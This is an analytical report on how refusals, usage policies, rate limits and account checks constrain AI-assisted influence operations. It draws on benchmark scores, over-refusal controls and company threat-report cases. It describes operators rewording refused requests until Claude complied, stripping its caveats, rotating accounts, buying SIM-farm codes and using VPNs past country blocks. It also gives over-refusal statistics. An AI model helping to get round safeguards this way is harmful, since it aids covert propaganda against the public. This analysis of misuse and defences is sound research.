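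Across the models, compliance was highest for the plain request for a post and lowest for the rewrite request. On this test, an operator who simply feeds claims into a model therefore does better than one who invents a cover story.

The OpenAI models behave quite differently from the smaller Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually wrote no post, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one every time and would have received the worst possible score on a test that only counted refusals. But GPT-5.6 Sol never made a claim more harmful, and it toned down more than a third of the claims. About another fifth of its posts apparently left the claim out or disputed it. This is what one would expect from training that rewards safer answers over refusals.

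At the other extreme, the Ministral models made the claim worse in more than 60% of responses. For example, Ministral 8B added a line about "turning deadly pathogens into weapons" that was not in the original. No more than 4% of the Ministral models' responses included a warning that a claim was false or doubtful, compared with 50% to 81% for the Claude models.

DisElect and InfoOps Bench used different prompts, judges and definitions of compliance, so comparing them gives only an approximate trend. In DisElect, most models refused almost nothing. By 2026, a few companies' models were rejecting or defusing most high-harm claims, even when the prompt gave no hint of who was asking, but most of the others still wrote the posts.

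### Harmless claims and over-refusal

A model could score well on InfoOps Bench by refusing to write about politics at all. To check for this, Quelle and colleagues ran the same test with 50 uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics or Finland and Sweden joining NATO.

All three Claude models failed to produce a straightforward post for about 30% of these requests, while the GPT-5.6 models failed for 3% to 5%. Some of Haiku's failures were posts that included unrequested advice about journalism ethics, which the judge counted as toning down the claim. Quelle and colleagues conclude that Haiku's low score on propaganda is partly a by-product of general caution.

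But general caution can't explain most of the score, since Haiku complied with 70% of the harmless requests and only 9% of the harmful ones. The gap between these rates is a fairer measure of whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It is 63 points for Kimi K3, 56 to 62 for the Claude models, 43 to 51 for the GPT-5.6 models, and at most 8 for the Ministral models. The paper's conclusion ranks the GPT-5.6 models among the best at telling harmful claims from harmless ones, which contradicts its own table, where Kimi and all three Claude models are ahead of them.

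Over-refusal also harms honest users rather than operators. A charity or local campaign whose request for a post is refused may well take its business to another company. That gives developers a commercial reason to keep refusals rare, particularly for political writing, where honest users far outnumber operators.

A second control used 50 factual claims critical of China, such as claims about the violent suppression of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests but only 18% of those involving these claims. Compliance fell from 96% to 41% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 88% to 24% for Kimi K3. For Kimi, a filter run by its developer, Moonshot, blocked 55 of the 200 prompts outright. The compliance rate of GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, barely changed.

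Quelle and colleagues infer that censorship accounts for part of the DeepSeek and Kimi scores on the main test. This is plausible if the filters react to any mention of a sensitive subject. But the main test uses claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state sources, which have little reason to repeat criticism of Beijing. The count of blocked prompts also covers only the China-critical control. The control does show that political filtering can hinder only one side. These models would be much less useful to an operator attacking the Chinese government than to one working for it.

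### How far to trust the scores

The judge's ratings differ from human ratings about 8% of the time. That hardly matters for the gap between Haiku and Ministral, but it could easily change the order of the three GPT-5.6 models. The newer models also have far fewer judged responses, around 1,100 each compared with 6,200 for each Ministral model.

All the prompts were in English. Quelle and colleagues expect models to comply more often in other languages, because safety training tends to be weaker there. This is a serious gap, since LKM's fake news sites published in about 20 languages and the Bangladeshi operator worked in Bengali.

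The tests also ran through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from software to many companies' models, so the results are closer to what an automated operation might get than to what someone typing into the ChatGPT app would see. They can't separate the effect of training from that of filters. Each score measures only whether a model will write the post, not whether anyone would read or believe it.

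Anthropic reports much better results from its own election tests. It used 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to create election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. Quelle and colleagues tested different versions of Claude, so the two sets of results don't strictly conflict, but the choice of prompts probably explains much of the gap. Anthropic wrote requests that either clearly broke or clearly followed its own policy, while the InfoOps Bench prompts leave out everything that would make the request look suspicious, as operators' requests more often do.

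### What refusals cost an operator

These scores allow a rough estimate of how refusals affect an operator's costs. Suppose an operator wants 1,000 posts that preserve claims like those in InfoOps Bench. In Musser's 2023 figures, a worker earns $5.47 an hour and writes 15 posts an hour by hand. Assume the same worker can review a model's post in one minute and recognise a refusal in five seconds. The price of generating such short texts is small enough to ignore.

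| Source of the posts | Requests needed | Staff cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 14B | 1,100 | $100 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1,570 | $120 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,250 | $205 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11,100 | $262 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7,580 | $411 |
| Human writers | none | $365 |

Toning a post down can waste more of an operator's time than refusing to write it, because someone has to read the post to notice that its claim has been weakened, whereas a refusal takes seconds to discard. Haiku refuses far more often than Sol but costs the operator only slightly more. Opus 5 is the most expensive because it often writes posts that don't do what the operator wanted, and by this estimate, having people write them would be cheaper.

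The estimate assumes that requests fail by chance, so another attempt might succeed. If a model rejects the same claims every time, no number of attempts will produce those posts, and refusals are more effective than the table suggests. The estimate also assumes that the operator wants only high-harm claims. At a site like DC Weekly, which was mostly filler, refusals on the few invented stories would have added almost nothing to the total cost.

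Even the largest difference in the table is about 31 cents a post. Refusals can add little to an operator's costs here because the operator can switch to other companies' models, which comply more readily.

Refusals may matter more for an operator's risk of getting caught. An operator using Haiku would send about ten times as many requests per usable post as one using Ministral 14B, which makes the detection term in the formula, qK / p, about ten times larger. This only helps if the company monitors refused requests and follows up on them.

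### Refusals in real operations

In the companies' published cases, refusals mostly stopped the most blatant requests while the surrounding work went ahead.

The clearest example is a case in the Central African Republic, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-04001. A Russian-speaking operator in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to prepare daily material for the radio station Lengo Songo. According to All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary group Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, the influence branch of Wagner and its successor, Africa Corps. It believes that Russia's foreign intelligence service took over Politology in late 2023. Claude wrote briefings, scripts and posts with pro-Russian and anti-French talking points. Anthropic also found forged gendarmerie and defence ministry documents, and a recurring effort to track opposition politicians.

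Claude refused to help the operator name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The operator then reframed the request, and Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the new version still identified the same people. If it did, the refusal achieved very little, but otherwise it may have protected someone from arrest or worse, which is more than most safeguards in this field have been shown to do.

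A milder objection did not stop the scoring of the station's staff. When the operator had Claude score them partly on political loyalty, Claude pointed out the political weighting. The operator reworded the criteria and kept the scoring.

The Malaysian case, GTG-84005, involved more negotiation. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri presented its election platform as a defence against disinformation, although it advertised a "military-grade" system for political operations in its own documents. The platform managed fake accounts and ran a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, which rewrote real Malaysian journalism and republished Russian and Chinese state media without attribution. The operators also used Claude to work on dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups.

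Claude refused part or all of what the operators asked for at several points. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation and objected to language that openly described psychological operations. Each time, the operators negotiated milder wording and continued building towards the same capability.

Much of this work was software development. Code that schedules posts or displays view counts looks much the same whether a marketing agency or an influence operation ordered it, so refusals triggered by alarming language will miss most of it. Operators can also discard warnings. In one Russian state-media case, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the operator had it remove the caveats and present everything as confirmed. The frequent fact-checking found in InfoOps Bench is therefore most useful against careless operators or automated systems that publish whatever the model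 returns.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes refusals that affected only part of an operation. The accounts probably belonged to staff at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li. But it did write comments and draw comic strips complaining that data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills. Many Americans sincerely hold that view, and the operators posted the material under fake identities, alongside links to genuine news stories.

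A second group of accounts in the same report got considerably more help from ChatGPT. It wrote batches of comments that harassed Chinese dissidents and repeated antisemitic tropes, which any refusal policy should catch. However, when one user asked for a concept for a system to monitor critics on social media, ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, with nothing on how to collect it. This partial answer withheld the dangerous part, so it was a more effective safeguard than a partial answer to a request for propaganda usually would be.

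Conspicuous requests still succeeded later in the year. Russian operators running a campaign in Latin America used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, as Antoniuk reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

People who give up after a few refusals leave little to investigate, so the published cases overrepresent those who persisted. But the companies have good reason to mention refusals that worked, and they describe very few in these cases. None of the refusals in the Central African or Malaysian cases ended the operation.

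Refusals may also delay influence operations, though the evidence is thin. Rewording a request takes minutes, and Anthropic doesn't say how long the Malaysian operators spent on it. ChatGPT refused to help one user with a plan against Japan's prime minister. The user returned about two weeks later with a status report that OpenAI could read, so the refusal may have delayed them somewhat.

A refused request can also alert the company to possible misuse. If Claude identifies a document as political defamation and the same account keeps submitting softer versions, that sequence reveals much more than any single request. Anthropic's internal systems found the Malaysian account, but the company doesn't report whether the refusals contributed. In the Central African case, Claude's objections don't seem to have exposed the operator, since Anthropic found the network only after the tip from All Eyes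 on Wagner.

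## Usage policies

An operator can click past a usage policy in a second, so the text alone does not slow an operation down. The policy may still deter firms that fear losing access, and it gives the AI company grounds to close accounts. The people who train the model also use it to decide what the model should refuse.

### What the companies forbid

Anthropic has the most detailed rules on covert influence. Its *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, has a section on "deceptive campaigns or artificial activity". Users may not create fake personas, accounts, media outlets or organisations to mislead people about who is speaking or "how widely a view is held". They may not hide who sponsored a message meant to sway the public or officials, or spread content through outlets that only look independent. They also may not build software for such campaigns or sell the campaigns as a service.

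Some of these clauses closely match Anthropic's own cases. One forbids planting content whose origin is disguised in the sources that search engines and AI systems use, and LKM designed its articles to raise its sites' search rankings. The clause on software would cover much of the work on the Malaysian platform.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (effective 20 November 2026) forbid using its services to "manipulate or deceive people" but do not name influence operations or fake accounts. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* also bans fake endorsements, testimonials, voter letters and comments. Propaganda unrelated to elections, such as comments about a foreign war, falls mainly under the general ban on manipulation and deception.

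How Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* applies depends heavily on whether the user means to deceive. The policy also bars "misrepresenting the provenance of generated content", which could cover an AI-written article published under an invented journalist's name.

| Company | Impersonation | Political campaigning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Banned if it misleads people; clearly disclosed parody and satire are allowed | Allowed unless it is deceptive or suppresses votes |
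| OpenAI | Banned, along with using a real person's likeness without consent in confusing ways | Banned when it means producing or distributing messages at scale |
| Google | Banned without explicit disclosure, if the aim is to deceive | Misleading claims about "democratic processes" are banned, if the aim is to deceive |

SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) governs the Grok models, which the company used to offer as xAI. It took effect on 14 August 2026 and opens with a general requirement that use be "compliant with the law, responsible and safe for humanity". An operator could dispute what that means, but SpaceXSI can suspend or terminate the account anyway.

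### How the rules changed

OpenAI had much tighter control over what people built at first. According to its changelog, it clarified in February 2021 that developers could not build tweet or Instagram generators. Until October 2022, developers also had to wait for OpenAI to approve their apps. The following month, OpenAI stopped requiring them to register and monitored for violations instead. The Kenyan operator had Claude write tweets in batches of 50. Software that did this would have broken the 2021 rules whatever the tweets were about.

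In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, the procedure it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Until then, the framework had barred OpenAI from releasing a model that still scored "high" on persuasion after safety measures. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules on campaigning and lobbying, its guidelines for model behaviour and its investigations of misuse.

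A usage policy depends on finding the people who break it, while a limit on a model's release applies to every user. Still, relying on usage policies instead of release limits probably reduces protection only slightly against the operations documented so far. They used AI mainly to produce more text, translate it and disguise its origin, and none seems to have needed an unusually persuasive model.

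OpenAI has not changed its main political rules since. A November 2025 copy of its *Usage policies* has the same clauses on impersonation and campaigning as the current text. However, the 2026 revision requires services to get OpenAI's approval before reselling direct access to its models. Anthropic also forbids unauthorised resale. On paper, these rules make it harder for an operator to use a model through a reseller that doesn't vet its customers.

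Anthropic initially had a much broader ban on political content, which it later relaxed. Its June 2024 policy told users not to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". Taken literally, that ruled out a letter to a local paper supporting a new bus route. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that the ban had limited policy research, civic education and political writing. From 15 September 2025, it prohibited political uses only if they were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or involved targeting voters and campaigns.

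Anthropic added a section on deceptive campaigns to its usage policy in 2026. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes the section as consolidating rules already scattered through the policy, so it probably changed little about what an operator was allowed to do.

The same revision loosened two rules. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared it with the 2025 text and found that it dropped the ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting" and no longer listed automatically generated content for publication as a high-risk use. High-risk uses require human review and disclosure that AI was involved.

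Both changes help honest campaigns and newsrooms, but they also remove simple grounds for acting against dishonest ones. A site that published Claude's articles automatically, with no human review and no AI label, used to break the rules even if its journalists were real. Now Anthropic has to show, or at least suspect, that the site is deceiving its readers. Voter profiling like the Malaysian platform's could still break the privacy rules, but only if it supports another banned use.

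### Grounds for bans and a guide for training

Anthropic used to reserve the right to act if it learned that a user had broken its usage policy. Since November 2026, it can act if it suspects that a user may have. This matters because the evidence of an influence operation is often circumstantial. The new wording also adds warnings and limits on use to the possible penalties, so Anthropic can choose something milder than a suspension when the evidence is thin. Acting on suspicion does increase the risk of penalising honest users.

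A usage policy can also let a company ban an account without proving that particular content is false or deceptive. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes bans on accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, some of which had asked for proposals for systems to monitor social media conversations. OpenAI cited its rules on national security uses, which now require its review and approval. If an operator works for a state, the customer's identity may be sufficient grounds for a ban.

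However, OpenAI doesn't strictly need detailed rules to ban users, because it also reserves the right to withhold access whenever it reasonably believes this is needed to protect its service, its users or anyone else. The detail mostly helps honest users know what is allowed, and gives the company a specific rule to cite when one of them appeals.

Governments can also get exceptions. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions in contracts with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, and OpenAI may exempt specific partners case by case. Nothing in either policy suggests that these exceptions are meant for covert propaganda, but governments run many influence operations, so it matters who gets them and on what terms.

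The policy also determines which responses count as correct in training and testing. Anthropic's election tests now treat requests for campaign content as legitimate, though the June 2024 policy prohibited much of the same work. Anthropic also tests Claude against simulated influence operations that involve fake personas, fabricated content or deceptive amplification.

A policy's strictness doesn't reliably predict how a model behaves. OpenAI has the tougher rule on campaigning, but its models refused far less often than Claude in InfoOps Bench. These facts don't strictly conflict, because OpenAI's rule concerns messages at scale and each test prompt asked for a single post.

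### Do policies deter firms?

If usage policies deter anyone, they should deter companies such as advertising agencies. An anonymous operator who gets banned loses an account, but an agency could also lose its reputation, its clients and access to a model its staff may use for ordinary work. Its loss when caught, K in the cost formula, should therefore be larger.

Yet Anthropic found that in two of its nine cases, a working advertising or marketing firm ran the operation alongside ordinary commercial work. One is clearly LKM, and the other appears to be the Kenyan operator, who promoted retail brands under the persona "SHANKI" or "Elkins Marketer". BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the technology company linked to the Malaysian platform, also took the risk. The platform's operators were pursuing a contract with Malaysia's national communications regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that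 they got it.

The timing of the LKM case suggests that stricter wording would not have helped. LKM's sites were publishing articles in coordination on 11 September 2025, four days before Anthropic replaced its ban on political advocacy with the narrower rules. If Claude wrote those articles, LKM was ignoring one of the broadest political bans any AI company has had.

Anthropic found the Kenyan marketer's operation after OpenAI passed on a tip about "recidivist activity" on OpenAI's platform. This suggests that OpenAI had already acted against the marketer at least once, so the marketer may have ignored that action as well as a policy.

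These firms may have judged the risk correctly. The text for a campaign of LKM's size costs less than $1,000 even from an expensive model, and an agency that loses one supplier can take both its covert and ordinary work to another. The larger danger is that clients find out, which depends on whether the AI company publicly names the firm.

Usage policies plausibly deter some agencies from running covert campaigns, but the known cases don't support this. Nor can they show how many agencies were deterred, because one that read the rules and turned down the job would never appear in a threat report. Large agencies with lawyers and well-known clients may well be more careful than the ones Anthropic caught. Better evidence might come from asking agencies whether they have refused such work, or from checking whether the price of covert campaigns rose after enforcement began.

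Usage policies have a clearer effect on people who campaign openly. In January 2024, OpenAI cut off the start-up Delphi for building Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the US congressman Dean Phillips. Delphi had made it for a super PAC, a fundraising group supporting Phillips's presidential bid. OpenAI's policy banned political campaigning, and the company could identify the developer and the chatbot's purpose. But according to *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*, the super PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source alternative.

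### Political consulting and covert influence

Political consultants write speeches, study voters, test slogans and draft posts for other people to publish, and influence operations need the same work. OpenAI calls such ambiguous requests a "gray zone" and gives translation, editing code and building a website as examples. Political consulting and influence operations usually differ in who is paying, whose name is on the result and whether the audience knows who is behind it.

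OpenAI and Anthropic draw the line in different places. Applied to some common consulting jobs, their current rules seem to give these results:

| Job | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a speech for a candidate to deliver | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write tailored emails to thousands of voters in the campaign's own name | Banned, even if a person checks each one | Allowed, unless the emails hide their automated origin |
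| Decide which voters should get which message | Banned | No longer banned by name |
| Write comments for fake supporters to post | Banned | Banned |
| Write a truthful article on a public issue for a sponsor who stays hidden | Unclear | Banned if it is meant to influence opinion |

OpenAI's rule depends mainly on scale and automation, which a company can partly observe in its own records. It can see that an account has requested 500 versions of a message, and sometimes that software is sending them straight to a mailing service. But the rule also restricts honest campaigns. OpenAI says the rule is meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI.

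Anthropic draws the line at deception, which is closer to what makes an influence operation harmful but much harder to detect from a prompt. Its rule on hidden sponsors is also so broad that it could apply to a trade association that quietly pays for a newspaper column, which may be legal and which Claude would be unlikely to recognise.

Honest political use is far more common than detected abuse. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations in the company's consumer app were specifically about elections or voting, and about 0.002% broke its election rules. That is roughly 250 election conversations for each violation, so a rule that wrongly blocked even 1% of the honest ones would block more than two for every violation.

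The violation rate is probably an underestimate, since it leaves out the programming interface that automated operations often use.

### Licences for open-weight models

When a developer releases a model's files, a licence takes the place of the usage policy, and some licences restrict how people may use the model. Meta's April 2025 acceptable use policy for Llama 4 bars disinformation, impersonation without consent and "false online engagement" such as fake reviews. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which covers a family of medical models, extends its restrictions to "Model Derivatives", so the rules still apply if a user retrains the model.

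Other licences don't restrict what people use the models for. Mistral released the three Ministral models tested in InfoOps Bench under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the similarly permissive MIT licence. Using these models for propaganda may break a law, but it doesn't breach their licences.

Where a licence does forbid influence operations, the developer still has to enforce it. It would need to:

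1. learn that an operation exists, without any record of the prompts
2. show that the text came from its model and not from one of the many others that write similar text
3. identify the person or organisation running the model
4. bring a case in a court that has power over them

An anonymous operator can defeat this at the third step, if the developer gets that far, and a state propaganda body can ignore it at the fourth. Even if the developer wins, ending someone's right to use a model doesn't delete the files from their computer. The developer can ask a website to take down a modified copy, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep using it and pass it on.

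A licence works better against a registered company, which a developer can name and sue, and against a business that rents out access to the model and has its own customers to protect. A hosted model's usage policy might deter much the same firms. Operators who hide their identity from the public have usually hidden it from the licensor too.

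## Rate limits and account verification

An operator who reaches the rate limit on one account can open another. The limit is therefore only as much of an obstacle as opening a new account, and how hard that is depends on account verification.

Two formulas give the cost of getting around a limit:

- accounts needed = daily volume ÷ daily limit per account
- cost of accounts = accounts needed × price per account × replacement rate

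The price covers everything the operator needs to open a working account, such as a phone number or a subscription. The replacement rate is how many times the operator has to buy each account over the campaign. It is 1 if the company bans no accounts and 3 if the operator has to replace each one twice. The result is part of A in the overall cost formula.

An operator who wants 1,000 posts a day from accounts that can each produce 100 needs ten accounts. If each account costs 26 cents and lasts a week, a ten-week campaign uses 100 accounts, which cost $26 in total. Halving the limit would add $26 and annoy many honest users. At the original limit, checks that raised the price of an account to $20 would bring the total to $2,000.

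### Twenty-nine accounts in Bangladesh

A lone operator in Bangladesh's Gaibandha district, whose case Anthropic tracks as GTG-54006, rotated through 29 Claude accounts. The operator invented Bengali news stories that promoted the Awami League, which lost power in the July 2024 uprising, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents. The operator turned the stories into videos for rural supporters with limited literacy, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for the work.

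Anthropic believes the operator rotated accounts to get around both usage limits and detection, but the limits seem to have been the smaller problem. The operator's program, fake_news_3.py, worked in fixed batches. The known output of 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts comes to about 100 batches, or only three or four per account.

If each batch took 10,000 tokens, all 100 would come to a million tokens. That is a high estimate even for Bengali, which models tend to split into more tokens than English. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, in November 2026 a customer on the lowest standard tier of the programming interface could generate 400,000 tokens a minute with most Claude models. At that rate, one account could have produced everything in under three minutes. New customers may start with lower limits, and the limits may have been stricter when the operation was running.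 But even at a hundredth of that rate, one account would have needed about four hours.

Anthropic traced LKM's whole network, with its thousands of articles, to a single Claude account.

The Bangladeshi operator probably had other reasons for using 29 accounts. Spreading out the work makes each account look less busy, and some accounts may have replaced ones that Anthropic had already banned. Anthropic's counts are minimums, so the real output may have been much larger. Free credit is a less likely motive. In 2024, Anthropic gave new users of the programming interface $5 for verifying a phone number, but three or four batches would not have used that up. By July 2026, Classmethod (2026), a Japanese IT company, found that it had to buy credit by card before it could use the interface.

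### Limits on text, images, video and agents

AI companies set rate limits largely to share out computing capacity. Anthropic also lists preventing misuse as a reason, but the limits have to leave room for honest customers, such as programmers who have a model work through a large codebase all day, and these customers use far more text than influence operations write.

The 12,000 article drafts priced earlier, for a campaign of LKM's size, would require 12 million output tokens. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, generating them would take half an hour with most models and two hours with Claude Fable, which has a lower limit. A person would need about 2,000 hours to review the drafts, so review by the operator's staff would slow the campaign far more than the rate limit would.

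Anthropic's spending cap is a little tighter. It limits customers on that tier to $500 a month, and the drafts would cost $672 with Claude Fable 5.2. The operator could finish the job the following month, ask for a higher cap, open a second account or switch to a cheaper model. Anthropic applies its limits to a whole organisation, so creating more access keys would not raise them.

ChatGPT no longer has a fixed limit on ordinary text, even for free users, a change that Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) dates to August 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* still reserves "safeguards against abuse", so an account that sends requests around the clock might be restricted. But by the formula, an operator who wants a few hundred posts a day now needs only one account. The free model is GPT-5.6 Luna, which preserved harmful claims in about half its responses on InfoOps Bench.

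Images and video take much more computing power, and companies limit them more tightly. OpenAI caps image creation and file uploads separately from text, without publishing the numbers. Google did publish daily caps for its Gemini app until it changed its system in May 2026:

| | Free | AI Plus | AI Pro | AI Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images per day | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Videos per day | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
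| Agent requests per day | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Days for one account to make 1,500 images | 75 | 30 | 15 | 2 |

The last row uses the number of image prompts in the Bangladeshi case. Claude could not generate images, so Anthropic thinks the operator took the prompts to another company's model. Under Google's old caps, a free account could have made images for only one batch a day. An operator with 29 free accounts could have made all 1,500 images in three days, so account rotation would have been much more useful for the images than for the text.

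The cap on video was the one that could have cost an operator significant money. Free accounts had no video allowance, so each account used for video needed a paid subscription. A channel that needed 30 new clips a day would have needed ten AI Pro subscriptions, at about $200 a month in total. The Bangladeshi operator used software to turn the text into audio and video, which was cheaper.

Google now measures use by the computing power it takes. Each user's allowance refreshes every five hours until they reach a weekly limit, and images, video, research reports and stronger models use it up faster. According to 9to5Google (2026), AI Pro costs $19.99 a month for four times the free allowance, and the most expensive plan costs $200 for 80 times as much, or between $2.50 and $5 a month for each free account's worth of use. An operator who can open free accounts for less than that each, and keep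 them for a month, saves money by using them instead of a paid plan.

Limits on agents, which do tasks such as browsing and clicking for a user, could in principle matter most. If an operator with 1,000 fake social media accounts had an agent log in to each one once a day, the operator would have needed five Ultra subscriptions under Google's old cap. But the Malaysian platform, which managed about that many accounts, used ordinary software that Claude had helped to write, and running that software uses none of the model's allowance.

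### What the companies check

The first check is usually a phone number, which the new user verifies by entering a code the company texts to it. According to Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*, every new Claude user must do this with a number from a country where Anthropic offers the service. Landlines and internet phone numbers don't work. One number can verify at most three accounts, so anyone opening 29 today would need at least ten numbers.

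OpenAI no longer requires phone verification for ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, in July 2026 it required a phone number only from developers getting their first API key, the code that lets their software use a model.

A payment card provides a second identity check, since a bank has usually identified the cardholder. This check applies only to people who pay, and it fails if the card is stolen.

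In an identity check, the user photographs an official document, such as a passport, and may also have to take a selfie to match it. For organisations, the AI company may also run a business check, comparing their name, address and registration number with official records.

Finally, companies block whole countries. They can estimate a user's location from the internet address and check which country issued the phone number.

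| Check | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Only for a developer's first API key | For every new Claude account |
| Identity document | For some products, features and models | For some capabilities, routine checks and suspicious accounts |
| Business records | For some products, including advertising | For organisations that Anthropic asks to verify |
| Blocked countries | Include China | Include China, Russia and Iran |

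Google's published conditions for Gemini subscribers concern age and country. Subscribers must be at least 13 in most places, and 18 in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In May 2026, Google's lists of countries where people could subscribe did not include China, Russia or Iran.

The two companies' identity checks have very different consequences for users who fail them. A user who fails OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* keeps the access they already had. The check limits access to the most capable models, which influence operations rarely need. An operator who fails can keep writing comments with an ordinary ChatGPT account.

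Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes an identity check that can appear when a user tries to access certain capabilities or during routine reviews. Anthropic also uses it when an account shows signs of abuse, such as reselling Claude or connecting from a blocked country, and bans the account if the user doesn't pass. Checking accounts that show signs of abuse spares most honest users the trouble, but it only catches operators who already look suspicious.

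OpenAI has a stricter rule on reuse, which lets a person verify only one account or organisation. An earlier version, which Singh described in Business Standard in 2025, let the same document verify a new organisation every 90 days. If a company applied the current rule to every account, the Bangladeshi operator would have needed documents from 29 people. That would probably have made rotating accounts much more expensive than any phone check would.

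Account verification would hardly have affected LKM, which used one account. As real businesses, LKM and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the firm linked to the Malaysian platform, could also supply genuine documents and truthful registration details. With a business check, the AI company would at least know whom to name if it caught them.

### The price of a fake account

Anyone who doesn't want to verify an account with their own phone number can pay to use another one. Vendors run "SIM farms", banks of thousands of SIM cards, and sell the verification codes that platforms text to them. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

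The researchers found 17 vendors and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. The index uses four vendors at a time, keeping the others in reserve, and records each vendor's price and stock of verifications. The researchers analysed a year of this data, up to July 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for five countries, and the last column applies these prices to the number of accounts in the Bangladeshi case.

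| Country of the phone number | Average price | Cost of 29 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $143 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $94 |
| United States | $0.26 | $7.54 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $2.90 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $2.32 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. They suggest that regulating SIM cards elsewhere could discourage online manipulation. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025.

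These prices are averages across all kinds of platforms, so the price for an AI service could be higher or lower. Vendors can sell codes cheaply because one SIM card works for hundreds of platforms. They recover the cost of the card from the most popular apps, and the rest is profit. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the study's leaders, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs are "absolutely trivial".

Cheap phone verification codes don't always work. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, codes from one large vendor worked 21% of the time and those from another more than 90% of the time. If the first vendor charged for failures, each working account would cost nearly five times the listed price. Much of the gap came from the type of number. Many platforms recognise and block the virtual numbers that businesses buy in bulk, whereas a number on a physical SIM card looks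 like an ordinary customer's. Anthropic's ban on internet numbers therefore probably raises the price of a fake Claude account, though perhaps only from cents to a dollar or so.

An expensive SIM card in one country doesn't protect an AI company that accepts numbers from many others. The study found that the price of fake accounts rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Both apps show users' phone numbers, so an operator who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where an operator can use an account registered in any country. They think demand from influence operations pushed the prices up, which is plausible but hard to prove from prices alone. The people an operation targets can't see which country's number was used to open a Claude account either, so the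 operator can buy the cheapest one that Anthropic accepts.

The increases were also tiny in money terms. A fake WhatsApp account cost $1.02 on average, so 15% adds about 15 cents.

When OpenAI dropped the phone check for ChatGPT, it may have saved operators only a few cents per account. It may also have lost the more useful ability to notice when several accounts share a number.

### Iranian institutions and the country block

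Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, but three Iranian state propaganda bodies used it. Anthropic tracks their accounts together as GTG-34001. One belonged to someone working for the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, part of the culture ministry. Another served a branch of the Islamic Propaganda Office, which ran a "cognitive warfare command room" from a seminary in Mashhad. The third was linked to a director-level official at the Bina Cultural Observatory.

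The users connected through VPNs, services that route internet traffic through another country, and verified their accounts with foreign phone numbers. Each institution would have needed only one number and one VPN subscription. The culture organisation has attachés abroad, so it may not have needed a SIM farm to get a foreign number.

With that access, the culture organisation's user produced plans for a nine-part international influence programme and for the funeral of Iran's supreme leader. The Mashhad group ran a "content factory" called Manjanegh, or Catapult, in which dozens of activists repackaged reports from the security services without saying where they came from. The group then paid to promote the material on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. The user at the Bina observatory wrote messages in the voice of a spokesman for the Revolutionary Guards. During the 2026 war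 between Iran, the United States and Israel, the operation attributed false claims to Western research institutes, including Brookings.

An influence operation doesn't need many accounts to produce a plan or a manual, because these take relatively little text and dozens of people can work from a single copy. A daily limit would have to be impractically low to hinder this.

The users revealed who they were in their conversations with Claude and by putting their institutions' branding on documents. Anthropic confirmed several identities from public sources. It does not report whether the VPNs or foreign phone numbers helped it find these users, although a user who writes in Farsi about a job in Mashhad while using a foreign connection is a good candidate for an identity check.

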